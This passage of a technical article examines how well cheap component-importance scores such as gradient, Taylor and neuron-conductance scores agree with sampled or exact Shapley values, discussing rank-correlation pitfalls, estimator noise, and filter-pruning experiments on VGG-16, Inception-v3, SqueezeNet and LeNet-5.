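| Spearman within the early layer | 1 | 0.6 |
| Spearman within the late layer | 1 | 0.2 |
| Average places gained, early layer | −1.75 | 0 |
| Average places gained, late layer | +1.75 | 0 |

So one coefficient is not enough to tell bias from noise. Averaging many runs would bring the noisy score's ranking closer to the Shapley ranking, but it would not help the gradient score, which makes the same error every time. Dividing the gradient score's late-layer values by three would correct it completely, but no such correction exists for the noisy score. For someone who prunes the four lowest-ranked components, the two scores are about equally bad. The Shapley values of the pruned components total 13 with the gradient score and 14 with the noisy score, compared with 10 for the best choice. But the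 gradient score would seriously mislead someone studying how the network works, because its top three components are all in the late layer.

Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the bias. If the gradient score inflated late components by 10% instead of tripling them, no component would change places and both coefficients would be 1. Any factor above 8 puts all the late components first and gives the same ρ of 0.29. When the two scores share a unit, as attribution patching and Shapley values can, it helps to compare their sizes too. Here the ratio of the gradient score to the Shapley value is 1 for every early component and 3 for every late one, which reveals the bias.

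### A depth bias in VGG-16

An older experiment on a real network, which used the single-ablation effect as the reference score, shows much the same pattern. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, trained VGG-16, an image classifier, to recognize 200 species of birds. They ablated each of its 4,224 feature maps (the outputs of its filters) in turn and compared the absolute change in loss with the Taylor score. Within layers, Spearman's coefficient averaged 0.73, ranging from 0.95 in the first layer to 0.54 in the eighth. When they ranked all the feature maps together, it was only 0.14. The Taylor score was fairly good at comparing feature maps in the same layer, but its scale varied with depth.

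They divided each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer, which raised the overall coefficient from 0.14 to 0.73. In the eight-component example, the same step raises it from 0.64 to 0.98, with only E1 and L1 in the wrong order. But this normalization assumes that layers are about equally important. If the true importance of the late components were three times the Shapley values above, the gradient score would rank the components perfectly, and normalizing it would lower its coefficient from 1 to 0.71. Something like this may have happened with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. On the ImageNet dataset, normalization lowered the coefficient of another score that takes little compute, the size of a filter's weights, from 0.67 to 0.44. A researcher should therefore use the reference score to check whether the layers differ in importance before normalizing.

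### High coefficients that hide a bias

Although a coefficient of 0.14 at least shows that something is wrong, a high coefficient can be falsely reassuring. Suppose we add eight dead neurons to the example, each with a Shapley value and a gradient score of zero. Spearman's coefficient, corrected for ties, rises from 0.64 to 0.95 because both scores rank every live component above every dead one. The gradient scores of the late components are still three times too high. Any network with many useless components can produce a high coefficient in this way.

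A bias that affects few components is even harder to see. Suppose that a score ranks 1,000 components perfectly, except that it puts the ten most important ones last. Each of the ten falls 990 places and each of the others rises ten places, so the squared differences add up to 9.9 million, but Spearman's coefficient is still 0.94. In general, moving the top m of n components to the bottom lowers the coefficient by about 6(m/n)(1 − m/n), which is small when m/n is small. A score could underrate a handful of redundant attention heads in this way, and those heads may be the ones the researcher is looking for.

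### A step-by-step test

The two scores should first measure the same thing, using the same components, inputs, metric and replacement for an absent component. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) shows how much the replacement can matter for input features. One feature in its simulated data averages 2 and adds its own value to the output. The feature's average effect is 2 when measured from zero and 0 when measured from its mean. Ranking features by the size of their effects therefore gives different results for different baselines, even when each feature's scores correlate closely across inputs. Koenen and Wright conclude that most disagreement between methods comes from baselines. That is probably too strong for networks in general, because their simulations contained no interactions between features, and interactions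 are a main reason gradient scores and Shapley values differ.

Next, we average the places gained within each group. Depth is the obvious grouping, but type and size matter too. For example, the gradient norm adds up over all the entries of an activation, so it may favor large components. We can also test whether the shift is larger than chance would produce. There are 70 ways to assign the eight components to an "early" and a "late" group of four. Only the true assignment and its exact reverse give a shift of 1.75 places in either direction, so the chance of this happening with random groups is 2 in 70, or about 3%. If we try several groupings, we should expect an occasional false alarm.

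Displacements can mislead, because a component at the top of the Shapley ranking can only fall and one at the bottom can only rise. If the late layer held Shapley ranks 5 to 8, a random score would put every component at 4.5 on average, so the late components would rise by two places without any bias toward late layers. In the example, the two layers alternate in the Shapley ranking, so a random score would shift them by only half a place. For real networks, it's safer to compare groups at similar Shapley values, for instance by regressing the score's rank on the Shapley rank and the group.

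Redundancy is the hardest property to group by because one has to measure it first. A simple approach is to compare what a component adds when it works alone with what the network loses when only that component is missing. Exact duplicates each add a lot alone, but the network loses nothing when one is removed. In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) distinguish two senses of redundancy: several components may each supply the same information individually, or the information may survive the loss of any one component. The two senses coincide for two components but can differ for three. Suppose any two of three components are enough for 30 points and a single one achieves nothing. Each component then adds nothing alone, and the network loses nothing when it is removed, though its Shapley value is 10. The simple approach would classify all three as useless, and only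 ablating pairs would show that they matter.

The next step is to compute the correlation within each group. If it is high in every group but the overall coefficient is low, as in VGG-16, the score is mostly inconsistent between groups. If it is low in every group, as with the noisy score, correcting the score by group won't help much.

The next check covers the top k components, which are the ones people will study. The simplest measure is the share of the reference score's top k that are also in the top k of the score being tested. In the 1,000-component case, this share is zero for k = 10. It is best to report the share for several values of k, because the result can depend on the choice. In the eight-component example, the gradient score and the noisy score each match three of the reference score's top four, but for k = 3 the gradient score matches one and the noisy score matches two.

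Signs need a separate comparison because many gradient scores are never negative. If a harmful component with a Shapley value of −9 is added to the eight, an unsigned score that exactly matches the size of every Shapley value has a rank correlation of only 0.4 with the signed values, but 1 with their absolute values. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) reports both comparisons for input features, using an overlap measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. On the Openstack dataset, the highest overlap between its Shapley-based score and SHAP, a tool for estimating Shapley values, was 0.69 with signs and 0.32 without. The averages hardly differed, at 0.10 and 0.13.

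The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. The Taylor score that Molchanov and colleagues used takes the absolute value for each input before averaging, so a component that helps on half the inputs and does equal harm on the rest scores high. Its average effect, and hence its Shapley value, may be zero. It isn't obvious which version is more useful, even for pruning. In their experiment, removing the feature maps with the smallest absolute effects preserved accuracy better than removing the most harmful ones first.

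Finally, confidence intervals on all of these numbers show how much they depend on the test data. To compute them, one can draw a new set of inputs from the old one with replacement, recompute both scores and repeat this many times. If the metric is an average over inputs, one can store each component's scores for each input and average them again without rerunning the network. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) made a simpler check of its reference score, computing single-ablation effects once on training data and once on test data. The two versions had a correlation of about 0.96, and switching between them didn't change the order of the methods it compared. If a reference score changed a lot when recomputed, even a perfect fast score would look bad against it, which is a particular concern with sampled Shapley values.

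Resampling components instead tests whether the result would hold for other components of the same kind. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for a coefficient of 0.64 runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.9 with eight components and from 0.60 to 0.68 with 1,000. The second interval is too narrow if components in the same layer share errors. In that case one should resample whole layers.

Repeating the test on networks trained from different random seeds also helps, especially if the components are redundant. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) reports that in ensembles of decision trees, when several input features carry similar information, changing the seed can swap their Shapley ranks while accuracy stays about the same. You can't tell from a single trained model whether such a ranking reflects the type of feature or chance in training.

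### Precedents from input features and training data

Checking scores that take little compute against Shapley values was already common for input features. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) did this for three networks in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*. The first network predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features. With so few features, they could compute exact Shapley values by running the network 262,144 times for each of 100 patients' records. The second classified DNA sequences of 200 letters, and the third recognized handwritten digits from 784 pixels. For these two, they estimated Shapley values by sampling until the estimates stopped changing, which took about four hours for 50 digits.

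They measured agreement in the size of the scores with root mean squared error, and agreement in their order with Spearman's coefficient. Their own approximation, which is biased in the statistical sense, came closer to the Shapley values than the other biased methods. It was also more accurate than unbiased sampling until the sampling had used many more runs. But both measures are averages over all features, so they show which method is most accurate but not which features each method over- or under-credits.

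The choice of measure can change which method ranks first. Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, trained four kinds of networks to output Shapley values along with their predictions, and compared these values on 25 datasets with those from a sampling method run until it converged. A large conventional network ranked first by cosine similarity, which compares the two lists of scores as directions in space, but the differences were not statistically significant. A network with learned activation functions ranked first by Spearman's coefficient, and the smallest conventional network was significantly worse than the other three.

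Accurate values don't guarantee a stable ranking either. *Efficient Shapley values computation for Boolean network models of gene regulation* (2026) approximates Shapley values for genes in simulated networks by switching genes off or forcing them on. Switching genes off gave a smaller average error (1.9% of the maximum value, compared with 2.9% for forcing them on), but the quality of its ranking varied more. A few close values are enough to cause this, because a tiny error can reverse their order.

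*Scalability vs. Utility* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) compares Shapley values with single removals for training examples instead of network components. It analyzes nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label a new example by the K most similar training examples. For a given test example, removing one training example changes nothing unless it is among those K, so with K = 5 and 1,000 training examples, the leave-one-out score is zero for at least 995 of them. The paper proves that, under a mild condition, the Shapley value correctly predicts which of any two training examples would help more when added to a random set of others. The leave-one-out score does so only for pairs among the K nearest. This is a good argument for the Shapley value if one expects to use the examples in new combinations, but a weaker one for a trained network that will always run intact.

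### From small networks to large ones

Exact Shapley values are feasible only for up to about 20 components, and a score that matches them on a small network can still be wrong on a large one. One example is the average of what a component adds alone and what the network loses when that component is removed. With two components, this score always equals the Shapley value, because there are only two orders in which to add them. For the three components of which any two suffice, each component's score is 0 but its Shapley value is 10, an error that tests on two-component networks could not detect. As the number of components grows, more of the Shapley average comes from coalitions that such a score leaves out.

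Larger networks can also contain more duplicates and more layers whose scores have different scales. There is less clear evidence that agreement declines with size. Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement between methods on a credit dataset with 20 features than on a criminal-justice dataset with seven. But some of their measures require both methods to put a feature in exactly the same position, which becomes less likely by chance as the list grows. Shapley values may also become less stable in larger networks. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) found that, in networks that combine several kinds of biological data, increasing noise disrupted the Shapley ranking of features more when one part of the network started with layers of 512 units instead of 128.

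A better approach is to repeat the comparison at several sizes and see whether the displacements grow. In the large network, one can estimate Shapley values for a random sample of components from each layer, while still drawing coalitions from all the components. Restricting the coalitions to the sampled components would reduce the problem to a small game again and leave out most of the interactions.

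## Sampled Shapley values and neuron conductance in Inception-v3 and SqueezeNet

In a network with thousands of components, Shapley values can only be estimated, so the reference score also has errors. Ghorbani and Zou dealt with this problem in two image classifiers. Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters and sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They trained SqueezeNet, which has 2,976 filters, to classify faces as male or female, and it reached 98% accuracy. They then compared the estimated Shapley values with neuron conductance, a gradient score for hidden units.

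### Sampling, truncation and a bandit rule

The basic procedure removes filters from the intact network one at a time in a random order. Each drop in accuracy is one sample of the removed filter's marginal contribution. Reversing a removal order gives an order of restoration, so averaging a filter's samples over many random orders gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value. Each measured accuracy is used twice, as the "after" value for one filter and the "before" value for the next. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that this halves the number of evaluations compared with measuring every marginal contribution separately.

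Estimating Shapley values by sampling still requires many removal orders. Ghorbani and Zou measured Inception-v3's accuracy on random batches of 128 images, so the smallest measurable change was one image, or 0.78 percentage points. The intact network's accuracy was 74%, or about 0.004 percentage points per filter when divided evenly among the filters. At that rate, removing a filter would cause one additional image to be misclassified about once in every 180 removals, on average.

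Truncation makes each order cheaper. Removing a random 10% of Inception-v3's filters, or 20% of SqueezeNet's, is enough to destroy the network's performance. Further removals then change almost nothing, so the algorithm stops measuring and records a contribution of zero for every filter left in the order. Most orders for Inception-v3 ended after fewer than 1,500 removals, so 3,000 orders took about 4.5 million evaluations instead of 52 million. (The paper prints 45 million, apparently a slip.)

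Because Inception-v3 collapses early, a filter's Shapley value depends almost entirely on what the filter adds when about 90% or more of the other filters are intact. Heavily damaged networks make up most of the Shapley average but contribute almost nothing to it, which weakens the objection that such networks are too unnatural to be informative. However, each filter yields an informative sample in only about 260 of the 3,000 orders.

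Truncation makes the estimates somewhat statistically biased. The accuracy threshold for Inception-v3 is 20% in one appendix and 10% in another. At 20%, up to 20 of the network's 74 percentage points of accuracy are not credited to any filter. With thousands of filters that each contribute little, this probably changes the ranking little, but it can badly distort the values of whole layers. The threshold for SqueezeNet was 60%, which a network that no longer works can reach by giving the same answer for every face.

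The last step is a bandit rule. Multi-armed bandit methods are named after a gambler who wants to find the best of several slot machines in few pulls. Here each filter is a machine, and the goal is to find the 100 filters with the highest Shapley values. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter and continues to sample only those whose interval contains the current 100th-highest estimate, give or take a tolerance of 0.0001. It stops when no such filters remain. After t samples, the interval extends on either side of the estimate by

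√(2 · ln(2/δ) · s² / t) + (7/3) · R · ln(2/δ) / (t − 1)

where s² is the variance of the samples, δ is the accepted probability of error and R is the range of possible contributions, which Ghorbani and Zou set to 1, or 100 percentage points.

On SqueezeNet, the bandit rule needed 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling, and truncation gave roughly another tenfold saving. The 8.7% figure slightly overstates the bandit rule's advantage, because plain sampling had to reach the 0.0001 tolerance for every filter. With δ = 0.05, the second term of the formula takes about 86,000 samples to fall that low, even for a filter that has no effect. That probably explains most of the roughly 100,000 samples per filter that plain sampling used. Ghorbani and Zou call the bounds pessimistic, and tighter ones would have made both methods faster.

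The SqueezeNet values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988, so concentrating on the top-100 boundary did little harm to the rest of the ranking. No such check is reported for Inception-v3, which has almost six times as many filters.

### How noise lowers a correlation

If a filter's marginal contributions have standard deviation σ and we sample M independent orders, the standard error of its estimated Shapley value is σ/√M. Suppose σ is 1 percentage point for a filter in Inception-v3. After 3,000 orders, the standard error is 0.018 points, more than four times the average filter's value. A filter worth half a point would stand out, but the ranking of ordinary filters would be mostly noise.

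In *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression*, Bell, Devanathan and Boyd (2024) use the standard error to decide when to stop sampling. They estimate from the samples how much the marginal contributions vary, use this to simulate the total error, and stop when its 95th percentile falls below a chosen tolerance. This relies on a normal approximation but avoids the very wide intervals of the bandit rule.

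How far noise in the reference lowers its correlation with another score depends on the reliability of the estimates, which is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the estimates. Sampling noise is unrelated to the score being tested, so it leaves the covariance between the two unchanged, but it spreads the estimates out. Therefore

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

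Suppose the true Shapley values have a standard deviation of 4 and each estimate has a standard error of 3. The estimates then have a variance of 16 + 9 = 25 and a reliability of 16/25 = 0.64. A gradient score that matched every true Shapley value exactly would have a Pearson correlation of only √0.64 = 0.8 with these estimates, and a researcher could easily blame the score for errors that are all in the estimates. Spearman's coefficient is close, at 0.79 if the values and the noise are normally distributed.

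Split-half reliability shows how large this effect is. We divide the sampled orders into two random halves, estimate the Shapley values from each half and correlate the two sets of estimates. Each half is noisier than the full sample, so if the halves correlate at h, the reliability of the full sample is

2h / (1 + h)

In the example, each half has a noise variance of 18, so h = 16/34 = 0.47, and the formula gives 0.64 again. We then divide the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability, so an observed correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

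The halves should use different images as well as different orders, because noise from the choice of images would otherwise appear in both and look like signal. With a bandit rule, some filters get far more samples than others, so it's simpler to run the whole algorithm twice. It also helps to compute the reliability of the ranks separately, because a few very large values can push the ordinary reliability close to 1 even when thousands of small ones are in nearly random order. Comparing the halves can't detect errors that affect both equally, such as those from truncation.

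For SqueezeNet, the published correlation of 0.988 between two independent sets of Shapley value estimates implies that each set has a reliability of at least about 0.98, because the correlation equals the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Ghorbani and Zou give no comparable figure for Inception-v3, and the reliability of estimates for one network doesn't carry over to another. They also trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which randomly switches filters off during training, and its Shapley values were more concentrated around zero. With the same sampling noise, the estimates for such a network are less reliable, so a gradient score could correlate less well with them without being any worse.

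Noise in the estimates can even make an unbiased score look biased. Suppose the true values average 0 in early layers and 10 in late layers, with a standard deviation of 4 within each group, and each estimate has a standard error of 3. Among components with an estimated value of 5, the early ones have a true value of 3.2 on average and the late ones 6.8, because estimates far from their group's average tend to be partly noise. A perfect gradient score would therefore seem to favor late layers when we compare components with equal estimates. We can avoid this by using half of the orders to match the components and the other half to judge the gradient score.

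### Newer estimators and recent uses

Antithetic sampling pairs each random order with its reverse. A component that comes early in one order comes late in the other, so its two marginal contributions often err in opposite directions. If their correlation is ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + ρ, which reduces it whenever ρ is negative.

When components interact only in pairs, as in the four-unit network, averaging over one order and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values, because each of a component's partners comes before it in exactly one of the two orders. *PolySHAP* (2026) discusses the same property for KernelSHAP, a regression method for estimating Shapley values.

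Most tests of these methods concern input features. Mitchell and colleagues compared existing sampling methods on decision-tree models, and antithetic sampling was the most accurate on all six datasets. Their own method, which draws larger groups of well-separated orders, did even better as the number of samples grew. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) found that sampling without pairs was worse on all its datasets, but notes that pairing isn't guaranteed to help. *Adalina* (2026) derives a condition for when it does. Bell and colleagues saw little gain when features were strongly correlated.

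Pairing each order with its reverse would have helped little in Inception-v3 either. A filter in the first tenth of an order is in the last tenth of the reverse, where the network has already stopped working and the filter's contribution is zero. Under this simple description, ρ cannot be lower than about −0.11, so pairing would reduce the variance by at most 11%.

Another way to estimate Shapley values is to combine sampling with regression. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) measure v for a sample of coalitions and fit a simpler function to the results, such as a set of decision trees. They compute that function's Shapley values exactly, then add a sampled estimate to correct for the function's error. The result is unbiased if they use separate samples to fit the function and estimate the correction.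 Across eight datasets, the error was up to 11 times lower than with permutation sampling, but the tree-based version did worse than KernelSHAP when samples were scarce. For a network like Inception-v3, one would also have to choose the coalitions carefully, because if all coalition sizes are equally likely, about nine in ten coalitions show only that the network no longer works.

The best estimator also depends on the purpose. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, found that methods that estimate all the values well don't necessarily find the top k well, and vice versa. Their method measures every player's contribution to the same random coalition, which makes the players easier to compare. A bandit rule works well for finding 100 filters to study or remove. But checking a gradient score for bias requires accurate values across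 the whole ranking, so it's better to spread the samples evenly.

In *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) used the same three steps to compute sampled Shapley values for the filters of ResNet-18, an image classifier. After the network learned each task, they froze its most valuable filters so that later tasks couldn't overwrite them. With ImageNet divided into ten tasks, the network reached 41.3% accuracy, more than any competing method that stores no old examples. This supports the ranking only indirectly, since the accuracy also depends on how well freezing works.

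Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value*, pruned networks whose connections carry learned curves instead of single weights. They computed exact Shapley values for layers with fewer than eight nodes, which have at most 128 coalitions, and used antithetic sampling for wider layers. When the range of the test data shifted, their rankings changed less than the standard pruning score's rankings. But their v(S) is the average output, so a node that raises half the predictions and lowers the other half by the same amount gets a value of zero, however much it matters for accuracy.

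*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) avoids sampling orders by counting only single attention heads and pairs. This can be inaccurate when larger groups interact. In the earlier game where any two of three components suffice, the pairwise formula gives each component 30 instead of its Shapley value of 10. The paper's value function is also unusual because it measures the entropy (roughly, the variety) of the heads' attention patterns rather than the model's performance.

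### Neuron conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced conductance to extend integrated gradients to hidden units. The method gradually turns a baseline input, such as a black image, into the actual image. At each step, it multiplies the change in the unit's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, and it adds up the products:

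conductance of y = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα

Here F is the output, y is the unit's activation, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual image. A filter's conductance is the sum of its units' conductances over all positions in the image.

In the four-unit network, shrinking the two inputs shrinks every unit's contribution in proportion, so conductance equals integrated gradients on the units. If we hold the target fixed, both also equal the Shapley values. But in most networks, some units switch on earlier than others, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that a unit's activation may rise and then fall as the inputs change.

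A unit's conductance can depend heavily on when the unit becomes active as the input changes. Suppose one input x rises from 0 to 1, unit P outputs 2x, unit Q outputs relu(4x − 2), and the network outputs P + Q, capped at 1. At x = 1, P and Q are both 2, and either alone would reach the cap, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. But P reaches the cap at x = 0.5, before Q becomes active, so conductance gives P all the credit and Q none. Integrated gradients applied directly to the units would give each 0.5, because this method raises both units together.

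In any single hidden layer, the conductances add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, so every layer has the same total. If one layer has 50 filters and another has 500, the average conductance is ten times higher in the narrow layer, regardless of how much the two layers matter. Shapley values computed for all the filters together have no such constraint. Ranking filters by conductance across layers may therefore underrate those in wide layers, though someone would have to check this in a real network.

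Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with single ablations in an Inception network with 5,484 filters. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters that each method ranked highest and measured how much the predicted class's score dropped when they removed each filter. These drops had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with gradient times activation. They argue that removing one filter is much like taking a gradient, which gives gradient times activation an artificial advantage. That defense is fair if single ablation is the wrong reference, but gradient times activation was the better score for predicting what happens when one filter is missing.

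Removing several neurons at once doesn't clearly favor conductance either. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) ablated a tenth of the neurons in a layer of a digit classifier and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second layer, the average error was about 256 for conductance and 255 for the gradient times the change in activation.

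### The comparison with Shapley values

Ghorbani and Zou compared the two methods by removing the filters that each ranked highest or, for the face classifier, the most harmful ones.

| Experiment | Shapley values | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to reduce Inception-v3 to chance | 30 | about 60 |
| Face classifier's accuracy after repair (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Filters removed to stop an adversarial attack on Inception-v3 | 16 | 20 |
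| Accuracy on ordinary images after that removal (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |
| Carousels recognized after removing the top 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
| Carousels recognized after removing the top 20 filters | 8% | 40% |

Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters did not change it. The test set for the face classifier had equal numbers of Black and white women and men. The Shapley-based repair raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. The conductance-based repair removed 105 filters, many more than the Shapley-based one, and was less effective. The defense against the attack was limited, since an attacker who knew which filters were missing could still fool the repaired network.

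The carousel experiment looked for filters specific to one kind of object. Ghorbani and Zou first excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, so that removing filters from the rest would affect the chosen class without disabling the network. They also tried zebras, police vans and dumbbells. The Shapley ranking generally found critical filters more effectively than rankings by weight size, activation size or single ablation, but they report conductance only for carousels. The test had 25 images, so the top-ten result is 5 carousels recognized against 16, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

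The Shapley value consistently did better, but the comparisons favored it. Ghorbani and Zou computed the Shapley values from accuracy after replacing filters with their means, then judged both methods largely by accuracy after removing filters. Conductance, like any gradient score, can't use accuracy directly, and it measures changes from a baseline image. For overall accuracy in Inception-v3, they also averaged conductance over 100 images but used 25,000 for the Shapley values. The carousel experiment used 25 images for both methods, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference in that experiment.

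They also state that the two methods require similar amounts of computation. On 100 machines, the Shapley values for Inception-v3 took 21 hours and conductance took 19. But they computed conductance separately for each filter. Two years earlier, Shrikumar and colleagues had shown that the formula needs only the activations and their gradients at each step, and that one forward and one backward pass provide these for all units at once. With 50 steps and 100 images, conductance would take 5,000 forward and backward passes on single images. The Shapley calculation needed about 4.5 million evaluations of 128 images each, or 576 million forward passes on single images. Conductance therefore needs far less computation when implemented efficiently, and the reported times reflect the software more than the methods.

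These experiments show that the Shapley ranking was more useful for removing filters, but they don't correlate conductance with the Shapley values or show which kinds of filter conductance over- or under-credits. Ghorbani and Zou report that the Shapley ranking's top 100 filters for overall accuracy tend to be in Inception-v3's early layers, while filters critical to a single class are more common in the deeper ones. They don't report where conductance's top filters are, so we can't tell whether its errors are related to depth.

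## Whether rankings predict the damage from removal in convolutional networks

Ghorbani and Zou tested their rankings of Inception-v3's filters by removing those ranked highest. Pruning removes the lowest-ranked filters, which the network should be able to do without. Ancona and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 in 2020, after using a four-unit network to show that common scores can fail.

### Removing filters from the bottom up

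Their VGG-16 classified the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, with 93.3% accuracy. They took one layer at a time, ranked its filters by a score and removed them one by one, lowest-ranked first, without retraining. After each removal they recorded how much the test loss exceeded the intact network's. The average increase over all removals in all layers is the area under the loss curve. A good ranking keeps this area small because the filters that matter are removed last. They also ran the test on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

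| Ranking | Loss-curve area, CIFAR-10 | Loss-curve area, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Taylor score | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Gradient norm | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Weight norm | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Random order | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Activation frequency | 0.56 | 0.30 |

On CIFAR-10, the gradient scores were hardly better than a random order. They beat it on Fashion-MNIST, but the Shapley ranking was much better on both datasets.

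The test suits the Shapley value because the Shapley average weights every coalition size equally, and the area weights every stage of the removal equally, down to the empty layer. But someone who wants to remove a tenth of the filters cares only about the start of the curve.

A second experiment was closer to real pruning. Ancona and colleagues pruned two whole networks without fine-tuning: the CIFAR-10 network and a larger VGG-16 that distinguished 200 species of birds. They computed the scores from only 100 images and pruned one layer after another, skipping the first four, which have few filters. They removed 25% or 50% of the units from the first network and 20% or 40% from the second. The Shapley ranking preserved accuracy best in all four cases. A random order came second on CIFAR-10 at the lower pruning level but did poorly on the birds, where the Taylor score came second. Estimating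 a layer's Shapley values with five samples per unit and 100 images took 4 to 22 seconds on one graphics card, so computing time was not an obstacle here.

### Averaging a score over inputs

The Shapley ranking in these experiments scored each unit by the mean of its Shapley values over images plus twice their standard deviation. Ancona and colleagues chose this score because they found that the same unit can help a lot on some images and do a lot of harm on others. Its mean may then be close to zero, and a ranking by the mean alone would remove it early, although part of the data depends on it. Adding the standard deviation gave significantly better results.

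Three imaginary filters illustrate the difference. The effects are reductions in loss, so a positive number means that the filter helps.

| Filter | Effect on each image | Mean | Mean absolute value | Mean plus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 on half of the images, −0.8 on the rest | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Q | 0.3 on all images | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| R | −0.5 on all images | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

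Pruning by the mean removes R first, then P. Pruning by the mean absolute value, which the Taylor score uses, removes Q first, although R is the only filter whose removal would improve the network. Pruning by the mean plus two standard deviations removes R first and P last.

The plain mean does worse even though the test itself averages the loss over images. One likely reason is that a well-trained network already has a loss close to zero on most images, so removing a filter from the intact network can raise the loss on those images but can hardly lower it. The filter's negative values must come mostly from coalitions in which many other filters are missing, and the first removals don't produce such coalitions.

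This makes the experiments weaker evidence for the Shapley value itself. The mean plus two standard deviations satisfies neither efficiency nor additivity, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to it. A fair comparison would also take the mean plus two standard deviations of the Taylor score, starting from its signed version. Some of the gap between 0.31 and 0.47 may come from the averaging rule.

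The sign of the plain average Shapley value is still informative when many units harm performance. Ancona and colleagues took untrained networks with random weights and two hidden layers of 2,048 units, and removed every unit whose average was negative. The best of five networks then recognized 50% of handwritten digits, up from about 10%.

### Comparing rankings with the best subsets

Loss curves compare rankings with each other but don't show how good a ranking could be. In a small layer, this can be found by trying every subset. Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024), in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, did so for a layer of 10 filters in a reduced version of LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten digits. For each K from 1 to 5, they found the K filters whose removal reduced accuracy least and the best K filters to keep. They then compared these subsets with the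 bottom K and top K of each ranking.

The score measures how much the sets chosen by a ranking overlap with the best subsets, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of filters in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It combines the results for the five values of K, giving larger sets more weight. A score of 1 means the ranking reproduces all five best subsets. By this formula, a random ranking would score about 0.25 with 10 filters and 0.12 with 20. The paper also constructs an oracle ranking, the fixed order that overlaps most with the best subsets.

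| Ranking | To keep, 10 filters | To remove, 10 filters | To keep, 20 filters | To remove, 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.702 | 0.916 | 0.332 | 0.33 |
| Ablation of groups of up to three | 0.584 | 0.878 | 0.332 | 0.364 |
| Shapley values estimated by regression | 0.678 | 0.916 | 0.398 | 0.33 |
| Shapley values estimated from sampled orders | 0.676 | 0.918 | 0.452 | 0.372 |
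| Exact Shapley values | 0.688 | 0.944 | not given | not given |
| Oracle ranking | 0.874 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.74 |

Adamczewski and colleagues conclude that the Shapley ranking is the best one to compute. But exact Shapley values did no better than single ablation at identifying the filters to keep (0.688 against 0.702). This difference is too small to favor either method, because one wrong filter in the top five of an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the score by 0.11. Shapley values were slightly better at identifying the filters to remove, even though single ablation has an advantage at K = 1, where the best filter to remove is by definition the one with the smallest single-ablation effect.

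In the layer with 20 filters, the sampled Shapley values beat single ablation more clearly, at least at choosing which filters to keep. Adamczewski and colleagues suggest that wider layers contain more redundancy, which single ablation misses. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only one layer of each width, and the wider layer is also deeper in the network. Without exact Shapley values for the 20 filters, we also can't tell how much the sampling errors mattered.

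A low overlap doesn't necessarily mean much damage. If removing either of two subsets lowers accuracy by nearly the same amount, a ranking that picks the slightly worse one still gets a low overlap score. Even the oracle ranking scores below 1 in three of the four columns, because the best small subset may not be part of the best larger one. For example, if filter 5 is the best single filter to remove but filters 2 and 7 are the best pair, no fixed order can select both correctly.

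In *Neuron ranking*, an earlier study on the same kind of network, Adamczewski and Park (2019) compared Shapley values with a score learned by gradient descent. They gave each filter a multiplier, made the multipliers in a layer add up to 1, and trained them while the weights stayed fixed. They call the resemblance between the two rankings striking. In the layer of 10 filters, the rankings shared four of their top five on one dataset and three on the other, but two random rankings would share 2.5 on average. The agreement in a layer of 25 units is more impressive on one dataset, where all five matched, but only two matched on the other.

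### Why fair credit need not identify the best set to remove

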